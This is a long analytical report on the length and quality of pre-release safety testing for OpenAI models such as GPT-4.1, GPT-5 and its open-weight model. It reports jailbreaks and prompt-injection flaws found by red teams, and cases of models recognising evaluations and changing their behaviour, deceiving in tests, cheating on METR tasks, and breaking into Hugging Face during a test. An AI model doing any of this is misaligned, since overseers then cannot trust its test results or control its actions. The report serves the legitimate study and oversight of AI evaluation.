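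### GPT-4.1, the model without a system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a family of models aimed largely at programmers, on 14 April, two days before o3. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, although it had published them for earlier models of this kind, according to CyberScoop.

When CyberScoop asked why, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to passages in the new version of the Preparedness Framework that prioritise severe harms and releases that might plausibly reach a dangerous level of ability that existing safeguards don't cover. The spokesperson also cited a 2023 post in which OpenAI said it would prioritise safety testing for models more powerful than any in the industry.

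The new framework is an odd justification for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card, because OpenAI says that o3 and o4-mini were the first models it launched under that framework. The older post is a better justification, and GPT-4.1 was probably not capable enough to raise new catastrophic risks. But OpenAI published a full system card for GPT-4.5 and let METR test it, even though it wrote in the card that the model "is not a frontier model." The distinction between frontier models and others therefore can't by itself explain the missing card.

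SplxAI, a company that does red teaming for businesses, tested GPT-4.1 after its release. Its researchers set the model up as a financial adviser with 11 security rules, reusing instructions they had written for GPT-4o. In more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse.

OpenAI had told customers that the new model needed more explicit instructions. Adding its recommendations to the old instructions didn't help, and sometimes made the results worse. The researchers did better when they wrote new instructions from scratch, but Dominik Jurinčić, one of the data scientists, said it took them four to five hours to get a version that worked.

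SplxAI's test shows a practical problem for businesses that replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 and kept their old instructions. Jurinčić expected many to do so, since OpenAI advertised the new model by comparing it with the old one. The test doesn't show that OpenAI missed a catastrophic risk, because a financial chatbot that wanders off topic is far less dangerous than a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. SplxAI also has a commercial interest in finding faults like these.

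Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, accepted that people could disagree about whether a company needs to test fine-tuned models, but he objected that OpenAI had dropped an earlier commitment to do so without clearly saying so. OpenAI may have tested GPT-4.1 carefully, but without a system card or a METR report, outsiders don't know which tests it ran or how long they took.

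## How long was GPT-5 tested?

OpenAI gives no overall figure for how long it tested GPT-5, which it released on 7 August 2025. Most of the outside groups whose time is known worked on the model for one to three weeks. The British government's AI Security Institute had been attacking the safeguards around GPT-5 since May. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports more than 5,000 hours of red teaming by over 400 outsiders. That is at least two and a half times the hours GPT-4's outside experts are likely to have worked.

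GPT-5 is a system of several models. A fast model answers most questions in ChatGPT, a slower "thinking" model handles the hard ones, and a router chooses between them. OpenAI calls the fast model the successor to GPT-4o and the thinking model the successor to o3. Nearly all the outside testing that OpenAI describes was done on the thinking model, so the longest and best-documented tests provide little information about the fast model, which most people talk to.

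### Who had GPT-5, and for how long

| Tester | What it tested | Time or dates given |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Safeguards against biological misuse | From May until the launch |
| METR | Ability to act autonomously | Three weeks |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Biological knowledge and skills | Versions labelled 13 July and 26 July |
| Microsoft's AI red team | 18 kinds of harm | "Several weeks," over several checkpoints |
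| Two red teaming groups | Prompt injection (hidden instructions in web pages or emails) | Two weeks |
| 19 red teamers with biology PhDs | Ways round the biological safeguards | 10 days, about 380 hours in total |
| FAR.AI, a safety research group | Ways round the biological safeguards | One week, 80 hours |
| Apollo Research | Deception | Not given |
| Pattern Labs | Hacking | Not given |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Hacking, biology, chemistry and safeguards | Not given |

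SecureBio's labels are the best clue to which versions the testers had. If the labels are the dates on which OpenAI saved the versions, SecureBio had the first for at most 25 days before the launch and the second, which OpenAI had trained not to refuse dangerous requests, for at most 12. The corresponding version of o3 is dated 3 April 2025, 13 days before o3 came out, so OpenAI seems to have had such a version ready about as long before each launch.

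OpenAI accounts for only 460 of the 5,000 hours, which went to two campaigns, one by the 19 biologists and one by FAR.AI. In the system card, the total covers all the red teaming, including a campaign in which 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and policing tried to plan violent attacks. But OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published five weeks later, attributes "5000+ hours" to three campaigns against the company's biological safeguards. The system card is probably the better source, because it is more detailed and OpenAI wrote it for the launch.

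### METR's three weeks and OpenAI's assurances

METR had about as long with GPT-5 as with o3. It studied whether the thinking model could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, survive and spread on its own, or mislead its developers about its abilities and sabotage their work. It tentatively concluded that all of these were unlikely, and expected them to stay unlikely after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

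METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about two and a quarter hours, up from an hour and a half for o3. The estimate is rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 65 minutes to four and a half hours. In a report on a later model that November, METR estimated that GPT-5 had an 80 percent chance of completing tasks that take about 26 minutes. It also found that leaving out seven faulty tasks would raise the task length for a 50 percent chance of success by about 28 percent, which is well within that confidence interval.

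The main advance over METR's earlier tests was the information OpenAI supplied. METR drew up an "assurance checklist" of questions about things that could make its results misleading. OpenAI answered that it had not artificially suppressed the model's abilities or directly trained it to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. It also said it knew of no technique that would drastically improve the model's performance and no evidence that contradicted METR's main results. METR could also read the model's reasoning in some of the tests.

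This kind of help can partly make up for a short test. METR ran out of time with o1-preview while the model's scores were still rising. If the developer has already looked for better methods and found none, the outside tester has less reason to worry about what another month of testing would show. METR said the background information made it much more confident than it had been in its earlier pre-release evaluations. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called the evaluation "a big step forward," but said the approach would need considerable work as models improved.

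METR probably took OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5 on trust, though, since most of them would be hard to check from outside the company. When it relied on a similar list for the later model, it said that it had assumed the statements were true and had not independently verified them.

More time would not have removed all of METR's doubts. An automated monitor reviewed the model's reasoning in 789 attempts and found no clear sign that the model was deliberately doing badly. But METR's staff read some of the reasoning themselves and found that the model sometimes recognized it was being tested and changed its approach to suit the test. In one case it identified the exact METR task it was working on.

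Apollo Research had the same problem when it tested the thinking model for deception. The model acted deceptively in about 4 percent of test runs, compared with 8 percent for o3. But it often reasoned about the purpose of the test, and did so less often in the runs where it went on to deceive. Some of its good behaviour may therefore have been a response to being tested. Another month of the same tests might not have removed this doubt.

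METR's last reservation was that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed before it got access. The dangers it studies can arise without a public release, when a company uses a model internally or when someone steals it. Postponing the launch to give METR six weeks instead of three would not have helped with the late access.

### What the government institutes had

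The British institute started work between ten and fourteen weeks before GPT-5 came out. Most of its work went into the safeguards, which GPT-5 shares with ChatGPT agent, a tool OpenAI released in July that can operate websites for its user. The institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked them again. OpenAI says the two teams met about once a week.

The institute had much better access this time than it had to o1, when it said limited time had kept it from assessing the model's full abilities. OpenAI gave it versions of the models with some guardrails removed, the company's internal policies on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the monitors that check the models' replies. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so the testers could keep working. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and by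 the end they needed sophisticated techniques to get past the safeguards as a whole.

But the work was unfinished on launch day. The institute had found a jailbreak that got past every layer of protection, and OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was still patching it. The company argued that anyone developing the attack would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account. That is plausible, because the testers had inside information and no risk of being banned, but it only explains why the remaining weakness might be tolerable and doesn't show that OpenAI had fixed it.

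The AI Security Institute confirms in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it had in-depth access, including to non-public tools. It gives no dates, so the May start date relies on OpenAI's account.

Even less is public about the American institute, which by then had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It had early access to the thinking model, but OpenAI doesn't say for how long. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes the collaboration only in general terms and doesn't mention GPT-5.

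CAISI's best-documented work that summer was on ChatGPT agent. CAISI had early access to the tool and kept testing it after the release. It found two flaws that an attacker could exploit by also hijacking the AI agent. The attack worked about half the time, and let the attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning about them. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker and found the attack only after further analysis, which testers can miss if they have to stop early.

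### GPT-5 compared with GPT-4

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time since training | About seven months | Unknown |
| Tester access time | Several months for the outside experts | About three weeks for METR; since May for the British work on safeguards |
| Time with the launch version | Four days, for the only dated test | Unknown |
| Tester effort by outsiders | Roughly 500 to 2,000 hours, from more than 50 people | More than 5,000 hours, from more than 400 people |

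Tester effort is the only measure with usable totals for both models, and GPT-5's total is much higher. But its testers averaged only about 12 or 13 hours each, near the bottom of the range for GPT-4's experts. OpenAI added many more testers, but there is no sign that each of them got to know the model better. GPT-4's experts also had months to see whether their findings changed the model, while many of GPT-5's testers worked in campaigns of a week or two.

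GPT-5's time from training to release can't be compared with GPT-4's seven months without a date for the end of GPT-5's main training run. It's also unknown how long testers had the launch version. OpenAI says only a minority of the testing in one biological campaign used earlier checkpoints of the thinking model, so those red teamers probably had something close to the final version. It's mostly unclear how close the other groups' versions were.

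### Did the earlier reasoning models justify a shorter test?

GPT-4 had no close predecessor on the market when OpenAI tested it. GPT-5's thinking model came after o1-preview, o1, o3-mini and o3, all of which customers had used for months, so testers already had software that worked with reasoning models, earlier scores for comparison, and an idea of how such models misbehave.

The results suggest that GPT-5 was only modestly more capable than o3. SecureBio found the two models about equally capable in biology. Pattern Labs found some improvement in hacking, but the thinking model solved none of the firm's four hard challenges. If a new model is only slightly more capable than one that millions of people already use, testers can reasonably spend less time looking for entirely new dangers.

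However, they only learn that the step is small by doing the tests. For example, in OpenAI's simulated attacks on computer networks, the smaller version of the thinking model did noticeably better than the full one. It solved one scenario twice without help, and with hints it became the first model to complete the online shop scenario that o3 had failed. OpenAI judged that this still fell short of a serious hacking risk. But anyone who assumed the larger model was more dangerous and tested only that one would have underestimated the hacking ability of the models OpenAI was about to release.

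The argument also applies only to the thinking model. The fast model's predecessor was GPT-4o, and experience with o1 and o3 is little help in predicting how the fast model would behave in an ordinary conversation.

The earlier releases justify faster capability tests of the thinking model, as long as its first results look like o3's, but not less testing of new parts such as the router, the fast model and the new method of teaching the models what to refuse. Earlier models had mostly learned either to help fully or to refuse. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, which can mean a general explanation without dangerous detail.

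### What OpenAI tested most heavily

OpenAI treated the thinking model as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice do severe biological harm. It called this a precaution. The decision made the length of the capability tests less critical. A company that wants to show its model is below a threshold needs enough time to draw out everything the model can do, but OpenAI assumed that its model might be above the threshold, so the important question was whether the safeguards would hold.

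Besides the model's own training, GPT-5 had two automated checks. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a second model checks whether each reply in them is safe to show. In tests, the classifier caught 96 percent of the biology conversations, and the second model caught 84 percent of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set. These results date from the release of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI did not repeat the tests for GPT-5 because it reused the same two checks.

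Reusing the checks saved time at a fairly low risk, since they are applied to the text whichever model wrote it. Outsiders also attacked the safeguards on GPT-5. The 19 biologists reported 46 possible jailbreaks, and OpenAI thought three of them contained information of practical use for a weapon. It says the second check would have blocked all three. Participants on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts, and about 1 percent succeeded against the model. OpenAI looked at 60 of the successes and found that the second check would have stopped 58 and that the other two were grading errors.

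FAR.AI found no attack that both got past every layer and produced high-quality answers. It did find weaknesses, and OpenAI planned to fix some of them after the launch.

### Long conversations and people in distress

The lawyers suing OpenAI over a teenager's death argue that it had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts. They point out that the model did much worse in newer tests with several rounds of conversation than in the older ones. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published two days before GPT-5's release, shows a similar gap for requests involving violent wrongdoing. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on these in the older tests and 63 percent in the newer ones.

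The number of rounds explains only part of the gap, because OpenAI also designed the newer tests to be harder. Still, the newer tests resemble real use much better, and OpenAI introduced them only in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent. The criticism therefore applies more to the tests OpenAI published for GPT-4o and o3 than to those for GPT-5.

OpenAI had better tests for GPT-5 and released the fast model despite some poor results. The thinking model generally did as well as o3 or better, but the fast model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers judged the failures on sexual content to be low in severity, and the company promised improvements in both areas.

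The larger gap in the testing was emotional distress. OpenAI wrote at the launch that it was still developing ways to measure emotional dependency and mental distress, with advice from clinicians. It said these problems were hard to measure partly because they seemed to be rare. But even a rare problem affects many people when a product has hundreds of millions of users.

Before the launch, Microsoft's red team found that GPT-5's thinking model could improve at recognising and responding to some people who seemed to be in distress. OpenAI had found the same weakness in earlier models, so it knew about it when it released GPT-5.

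OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, eight weeks after GPT-5's launch, having worked with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of what the company wanted. OpenAI also created new sets of tests to compare the October model with the 15 August version. If OpenAI's own measurements are roughly right, the model it launched in August had a serious fault that it could greatly reduce in a couple of months.

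This is the best argument that OpenAI should have tested GPT-5 for longer, but people would have spent those two months talking to GPT-4o, which was more inclined to flatter them and agree with whatever they said. On OpenAI's test for this, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052. In early trials with real users, OpenAI found that such behaviour fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users. For someone in distress, GPT-5 may have been an improvement even with its faults. OpenAI could have avoided the choice by developing the tests for distress earlier, since it knew of the problem before GPT-5.

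### The open-weight model that OpenAI held back

In the same weeks, OpenAI did postpone another release for safety testing. It had planned to launch its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in mid-July. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run and modify the model. On 11 July, Sam Altman said that the company needed more time to run safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that he didn't know how long this would take, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

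OpenAI released the model in two sizes on 5 August, as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, so the delay lasted about three weeks. The model had been delayed before, according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*.

Aidan Clark, who leads research at OpenAI, explained the higher standard by saying, "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI can patch or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but once it has published a model's parameters, it can't take them back or stop people from training the model not to refuse requests.

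OpenAI therefore tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training private versions to comply with harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. In April, critics had accused OpenAI of neglecting this kind of fine-tuning. The researchers used a nearly final checkpoint, but the results in the model card are for the release version. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach the High level in either area.

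Three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, examined the method. They read an early draft of the paper, saw unpublished details of the training and questioned the researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the highly urgent ones. For example, it added a test of whether the model could correct faulty laboratory procedures. It declined to rerun all the tests with stronger software around the model because it expected little gain.

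It isn't clear which of this work OpenAI did during the extra three weeks, or whether it also used the time to improve the product. But Altman postponed the launch indefinitely only days before it was due, whereas OpenAI had launched GPT-4o on schedule although staff had asked for more time. GPT-5 came out two days after the open-weight models, while OpenAI was still patching the jailbreak that the British institute had found.

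## Does less time mean weaker testing?

Less time weakens testing most when OpenAI releases a new kind of model, because testers first have to work out how to test it. It does much less harm when the model resembles the last one and testers can rerun tests they already trust. OpenAI's launches from GPT-4 to GPT-5 included both kinds of model, so no single number of days would have been right for all of them.

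### Why testing takes time

The most quoted evidence for long testing comes from an April 2025 Financial Times story, reproduced in Goldbach's blog post *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (2025). One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If that is typical, people who had less than a week with o3 would have stopped testing long before they could find such capabilities.

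But two months of testing may not have involved much work. GPT-4's outside experts spent 10 to 40 hours each over several months. An expert who spread 40 hours evenly over six months would have worked about 13 hours by the end of the second month, less than two days of full-time work. OpenAI also gave its testers a series of versions, and the first ones may not have had the ability. The source could have been working on GPT-4 full time, though, in which case two months was a long search. The claim is decent evidence that testers miss things at first, but it doesn't show that they need two months.

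A better argument for more testing time is that the steps of a test have to happen in order. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, calls on developers of the most advanced models to allow enough time to design or adapt tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. A team can only start debugging a test on a new model once it has access, and it can't trust the scores until the debugging is done. When METR's access to o1-preview ended, the model's scores were still rising as METR improved its software.

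Apollo Research had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. According to miclchen, Apollo received its first checkpoint twelve days before the launch and decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Too little time can lead to wrong results, but in this case it led to no formal assessment, which readers can easily interpret.

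Safeguards also need repeated rounds of testing and repair. Testers find weaknesses, engineers fix them, and testers attack again, as the British institute and OpenAI did with GPT-5 from May 2025. More testers can find the first weaknesses sooner, but they still have to wait for the fixes.

Some faults appear only after people have used a model for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that staff saw during internal use and that the company's existing pre-release tests had missed. A model that works on one task for days also needs some tests that last for days, however many testers there are.

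### What can make testing faster

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened its testing, but it disputed that the testing had become worse.

The defence is partly right, because once staff have written a set of dangerous questions and a way to grade the answers, a computer can run them on every new checkpoint overnight. Automation can also do some of the reading. METR had an AI model review GPT-5's written reasoning, and the model detected many cases of cheating.

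However, an automated test finds only the kind of fault that someone designed it to find. In spring 2025, ChatGPT began to flatter users and encourage some of their delusions. Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, concluded in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company had not run the right tests for this behaviour. Running its existing tests for another month would probably have made no difference.

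The tests can also be wrong. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for its open-weight model and asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, which measures whether a model can correct faulty laboratory instructions. An earlier version of the test had overestimated what models could do, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. Even when a computer can run a test quickly, someone has to spend time checking the test for flaws.

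Tests also stop being useful once most models get nearly everything right, and harder replacements are expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, describes a request for a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal says his team would need to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Some of the time that automation saves on old tests has to go into making new ones.

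Experience and parallel work also help, and the developer can too. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, OpenAI supplied a setup guide for its coding software. Such help can spare testers some of the work that used up METR's few days with o1-preview.

The other main argument for shorter tests is that many new models are small steps from models already in use. For example, METR tested GPT-4.5 for a week and thought it unlikely to pose large risks. METR said this belief came mainly from its general understanding of what such models could and couldn't do, and the test results were consistent with it.

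METR developed this approach further for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. METR checked whether the model fitted the trend of earlier models, extended the trend, and compared the predicted abilities with those a catastrophe would require. This is a sensible use of two weeks, but METR also relied on OpenAI's assurances that it had not overlooked any tools or techniques that would make the model much stronger.

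Small steps can add up, though, if a company excuses each model from full testing because it resembles the one before. The EU code has a good rule against this. A company may skip outside evaluation of a model that is about as safe as an earlier one, but only if the earlier model went through a full assessment or was on the market before the code appeared. The company must also run quick tests to show that the new model is not materially more capable than the earlier one.

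### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple model of searching for a fault makes the disagreement over automation clearer. Suppose testers find a particular fault at a constant rate r. The chance that they find it within time t is then

1 − e^(−rt)

where e is about 2.718. A constant rate means that the chance of finding the fault in the next hour is the same however long the testers have already looked. On average they need a time of 1/r, so if the average is eight weeks, r is one-eighth per week.

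| Time spent testing | Effort per week | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Normal | 12% |
| 3 weeks | Normal | 31% |
| 4 weeks | Normal | 39% |
| 26 weeks | Normal | 96% |
| 1 week | Eight times normal | 63% |

The eight-week average is invented, and the percentages are not estimates for any OpenAI model. In this simple case only the product of r and t matters, so one week at eight times the effort is as good as eight ordinary weeks. OpenAI in effect argues that automation has raised r. To replace 26 weeks with one and keep the 96 percent chance, automation would have to raise r 26-fold.

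Extra time also matters more for some faults than for others. If a fault takes two days to find on average, testers have a 97 percent chance of finding it within a week. They have only a 22 percent chance of finding a fault that takes two years on average, even with 26 weeks of testing. Cutting the schedule from months to days mostly reduces the chance of finding faults between these extremes.

Real testing differs from the model in ways that usually make short periods look worse. If testers must spend two weeks adapting their software before they can find anything, three weeks of access gives them a 12 percent chance instead of 31 percent, and one week gives them no chance, even with eight times the effort. Adding researchers also can't shorten a required wait, such as the week before OpenAI's follow-up survey on GPT-4o's persuasiveness.

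Doubling the number of testers also doesn't double r if the new testers try the same attacks. They may need a new idea, which could come on the first morning or not at all in six months. If no test covers a fault, r is zero and more time doesn't help. More time also doesn't help if a model misbehaves only when it doesn't detect a test, unless the testers find a way to make the test look like ordinary use.

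### Testing one version and releasing another

A long testing period is less useful if the company then releases a different model. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI ran safety tests on checkpoints that it later updated to improve performance and capabilities. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched.

OpenAI is more careful in its own documents. The o3-mini system card warns that the exact performance of the model customers use may vary with system updates, final parameters (the numbers that make up the model) and the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model). The warning could be boilerplate, and OpenAI says elsewhere in the card that the differences were small.

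OpenAI's "basically identical" reply may well be true of o3-mini, but it wasn't true of the version of GPT-4 that the Alignment Research Center tested. If Roon was right, it also wasn't true of the checkpoint that OpenAI tested for o1. OpenAI may have been talking only about its most recent models.

Giving evaluators more time can mean giving them an earlier version of the model. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a model may change so much during 20 business days that the version evaluators received is too different from the one the company releases. A company can therefore report longer access by handing out an early checkpoint, without learning more about the model it will release.

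One solution is to stop changing the model for a month, which is expensive. Another is to test an early version at length and then rerun the quicker tests on the launch version. OpenAI did something like this for o3, running a final set of automated tests on the launch candidates. If the two versions' scores match, most of the earlier test results probably still apply.

The second approach works only if the quick tests can detect the changes that matter. ChatGPT's flattery problem in 2025 shows the risk. It arose in a product that OpenAI had already tested and sold, and OpenAI had no suitable test for it. OpenAI's assurances would be much easier to believe if it published both versions' scores on the same tests.

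OpenAI also changes its models after launch. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* uses comparison scores from the latest version of o1, and these may differ slightly from the scores OpenAI published when o1 launched. Giving testers a month with the exact launch version would be valuable, but they would still need to repeat their tests after later updates.

### The fine-tuned versions OpenAI promised to test

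OpenAI had also committed to testing specially trained versions of its models to find out how dangerous they could become. For example, staff could collect specialised virology material, fine-tune a model on it, and test whether the result could help someone make a virus more transmissible. Without that extra training, a model may look safer than it would be if someone were determined to misuse it.

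According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had fine-tuned models for safety testing only in a limited way, using an older and less capable model, and had never reported how o1 or o3-mini would score after fine-tuning. The Decoder notes that OpenAI mentions a fine-tuned GPT-4o solving one biological task in o3-mini's safety report but gives no results for newer models.

Adler told the newspaper that if OpenAI was not following through on the commitment, "the public deserves to know." In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he praises the commitment as stronger than any other company's, but he found little public evidence that OpenAI was keeping it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, commented that he had raised the issue in 2022, when his team was starting this kind of testing. He had warned that the tests would be "worse than useless"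 if companies never made fine-tuning an important part of them, and colleagues had assured him that this would happen eventually.

OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for such tests. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because OpenAI had made the commitment without one. People familiar with the tests gave the Financial Times a more practical explanation, which was the cost of hiring experts, creating datasets, and using OpenAI's own engineers and computing power.

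It's less clear how much the missing tests matter. A customer who uses a model through OpenAI's website can't retrain it on virology. Fine-tuning tests are most valuable for models that outsiders can modify, such as open-weight models or GPT-4o, which OpenAI's business customers could fine-tune. They are still useful for other models, because someone might steal one and retrain it, and because a fine-tuned version can give early warning of what the next model will be able to do without fine-tuning.

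One reader of Adler's argument objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because people keep building better software around the model. That is a fair point, and it limits any test done before release. But, as another commenter replied, companies sometimes already have specialised versions of their own, and they don't seem to test those either.

OpenAI ran serious fine-tuning tests in the summer of 2025, before releasing its open-weight model. It showed METR early results from o4-mini, so by then it had fine-tuned that recent reasoning model as well as GPT-4o. It asked reviewers for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR made 17, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR considered five of its six most urgent requests met. It considered the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for rating a model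 as High risk, only partly addressed.

The 14-day limit shows how a deadline can weaken testing, because a reviewer who thought of a valuable two-month experiment could not usefully propose it. But OpenAI made real improvements within the limit, including extra training on biology procedures with deliberate errors. The earlier gap in its fine-tuning tests therefore probably had as much to do with priorities and money as with a lack of time.

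### What evaluators say they need

The EU code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and test methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives a similar figure for substantially new systems. Both figures appear to be expert judgements rather than experimental results, but they are consistent with how long testers say they need to adapt and debug their tests.

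METR had just about that long with GPT-5. It received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before the launch, and spent three of those four weeks on its evaluation. Miclchen's compilation shows that several later evaluations at both OpenAI and Anthropic were shorter.

| Model | Evaluator | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Eight days |
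| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Many evaluations have no published length, so those in the table may not be typical, but they suggest that four weeks had not become the norm.

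*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reports that evaluators with one to three weeks can often identify only obvious weaknesses, while those with longer can build tests for the particular model and repeat them often enough to get reliable statistics. The paper assumes that the number of staff stays the same, so more days also mean more hours of expert work, and much of its argument for longer access is an argument for those extra hours.

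Access to the model can matter as much as time. Testers told Axios that they often shared a single connection to a model with other groups and quickly reached its usage limit. A group with three weeks and a low limit might run fewer tests than a group with one week and no limit, so comparing the published number of days would be misleading.

Many evaluators also want to see inside the model. With black-box access, they can only send prompts and read the output. White-box access lets them examine and change the model's internal calculations. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access because a deceptive model that recognises tests could behave well during them and differently afterwards. Its written reasoning might not reveal that it had noticed the test, so reading its output for another month would be a poor way to find out.

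There is little direct evidence on whether longer access changes results. The best experiment would give equally skilled teams the same model for different lengths of time, and nobody seems to have published one. METR had more time with GPT-5 than with earlier models and was more confident in its results, but it attributed this mainly to the information OpenAI supplied. In the British institute's tests, models' hacking scores rose when they were given a larger computing budget, which is evidence that more effort changes results but doesn't show whether more days would.

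METR had good access to GPT-5.6 Sol when it evaluated the model in June 2026, but its estimate of the model's time horizon still depended heavily on how it counted cheating. METR had the final checkpoint, a version it calls "railfree," and the model's raw reasoning. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. Counting cheating as failure gave an estimate of about 11 hours, while counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400.

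METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. More weeks with the same tasks would not have settled how to count the cheating, although METR could have used the time to write tasks that were harder to cheat on. It still judged, based on other scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones. METR said evaluators would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, which a traditional test before release can't provide, to find out whether future models were learning to evade the company's monitoring.

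Some evaluators would rather start testing earlier than get more time before launch. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued that a capable model with bad aims could already cause harm during training or internal tests. He had a recent example, since OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a safety test. An extra month of testing between the end of training and the launch would come too late to prevent that kind of harm.

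### Which measure best tracks quality

Tester effort is the best of the usual measures, because most of the benefit of extra days comes from the extra work people and computers do. The measure has to include computing and usage limits as well as person-hours. But more effort can only partly make up for less calendar time. Four weeks of access is a reasonable minimum for a new kind of model, while a week may be enough to confirm that a small update is as small as the company expects.

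Time with the launch version has a narrower use, which is to repeat the important tests and act on a bad result. A few days may be enough to repeat the tests but are rarely enough to respond to what they find. Time since training is the weakest measure, because a company can spend six months improving a product and only a few days testing it.

An even better sign of quality is whether testers were still learning much when they stopped. METR's six days with o1-preview were too short, because the model's scores were still rising when METR's access ended. OpenAI's assurances suggest that METR's three weeks with GPT-5 came closer to completing the capability tests. The British institute had about three months with GPT-5's safeguards, but by this standard its work was less finished than METR's work on GPT-5, because when the model launched, OpenAI was still patching a hole the institute had found.

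## Who decides how long testing lasts?

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, decides when a model has had enough safety testing. Since December 2023, the Preparedness Framework has set out the tests and reviews that come before that decision, but neither published version sets a minimum testing time. OpenAI can therefore give outside evaluators four days with a new kind of model, even if they want four weeks, without breaking its own rules.

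### From the launch date to the final decision

The framework covers only what staff must do before a release, not how OpenAI chooses the launch date. For GPT-4o, the company's leaders chose the day before a Google conference, and the testers had to finish by then.

The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but it covers an incremental update only if the model's abilities have risen unexpectedly. Staff first check whether the framework applies, and the Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases.

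Staff then run a set of automated tests on the model and send the results to the group. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a danger threshold. It can also recommend a "deep dive," such as red teaming by experts, a laboratory study or an evaluation by an outside organisation. This is the group's best way to lengthen testing, since these usually take much longer than automated tests.

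The 2025 version has two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could make an existing danger much worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases such a model. A model with Critical capability could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing the model. Staff describe the safeguards in a second report, and the group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose stronger safeguards.

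All of this is advice, and the chief executive or his designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. He also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms.

In both versions, leaders may decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster," or delay a decision by prolonging debate. This is the closest either version comes to a rule about time, and it restricts the reviewers. Both versions have a separate fast-track procedure for emergencies, when waiting for a committee could be dangerous, though OpenAI may have had emergencies in mind here too.

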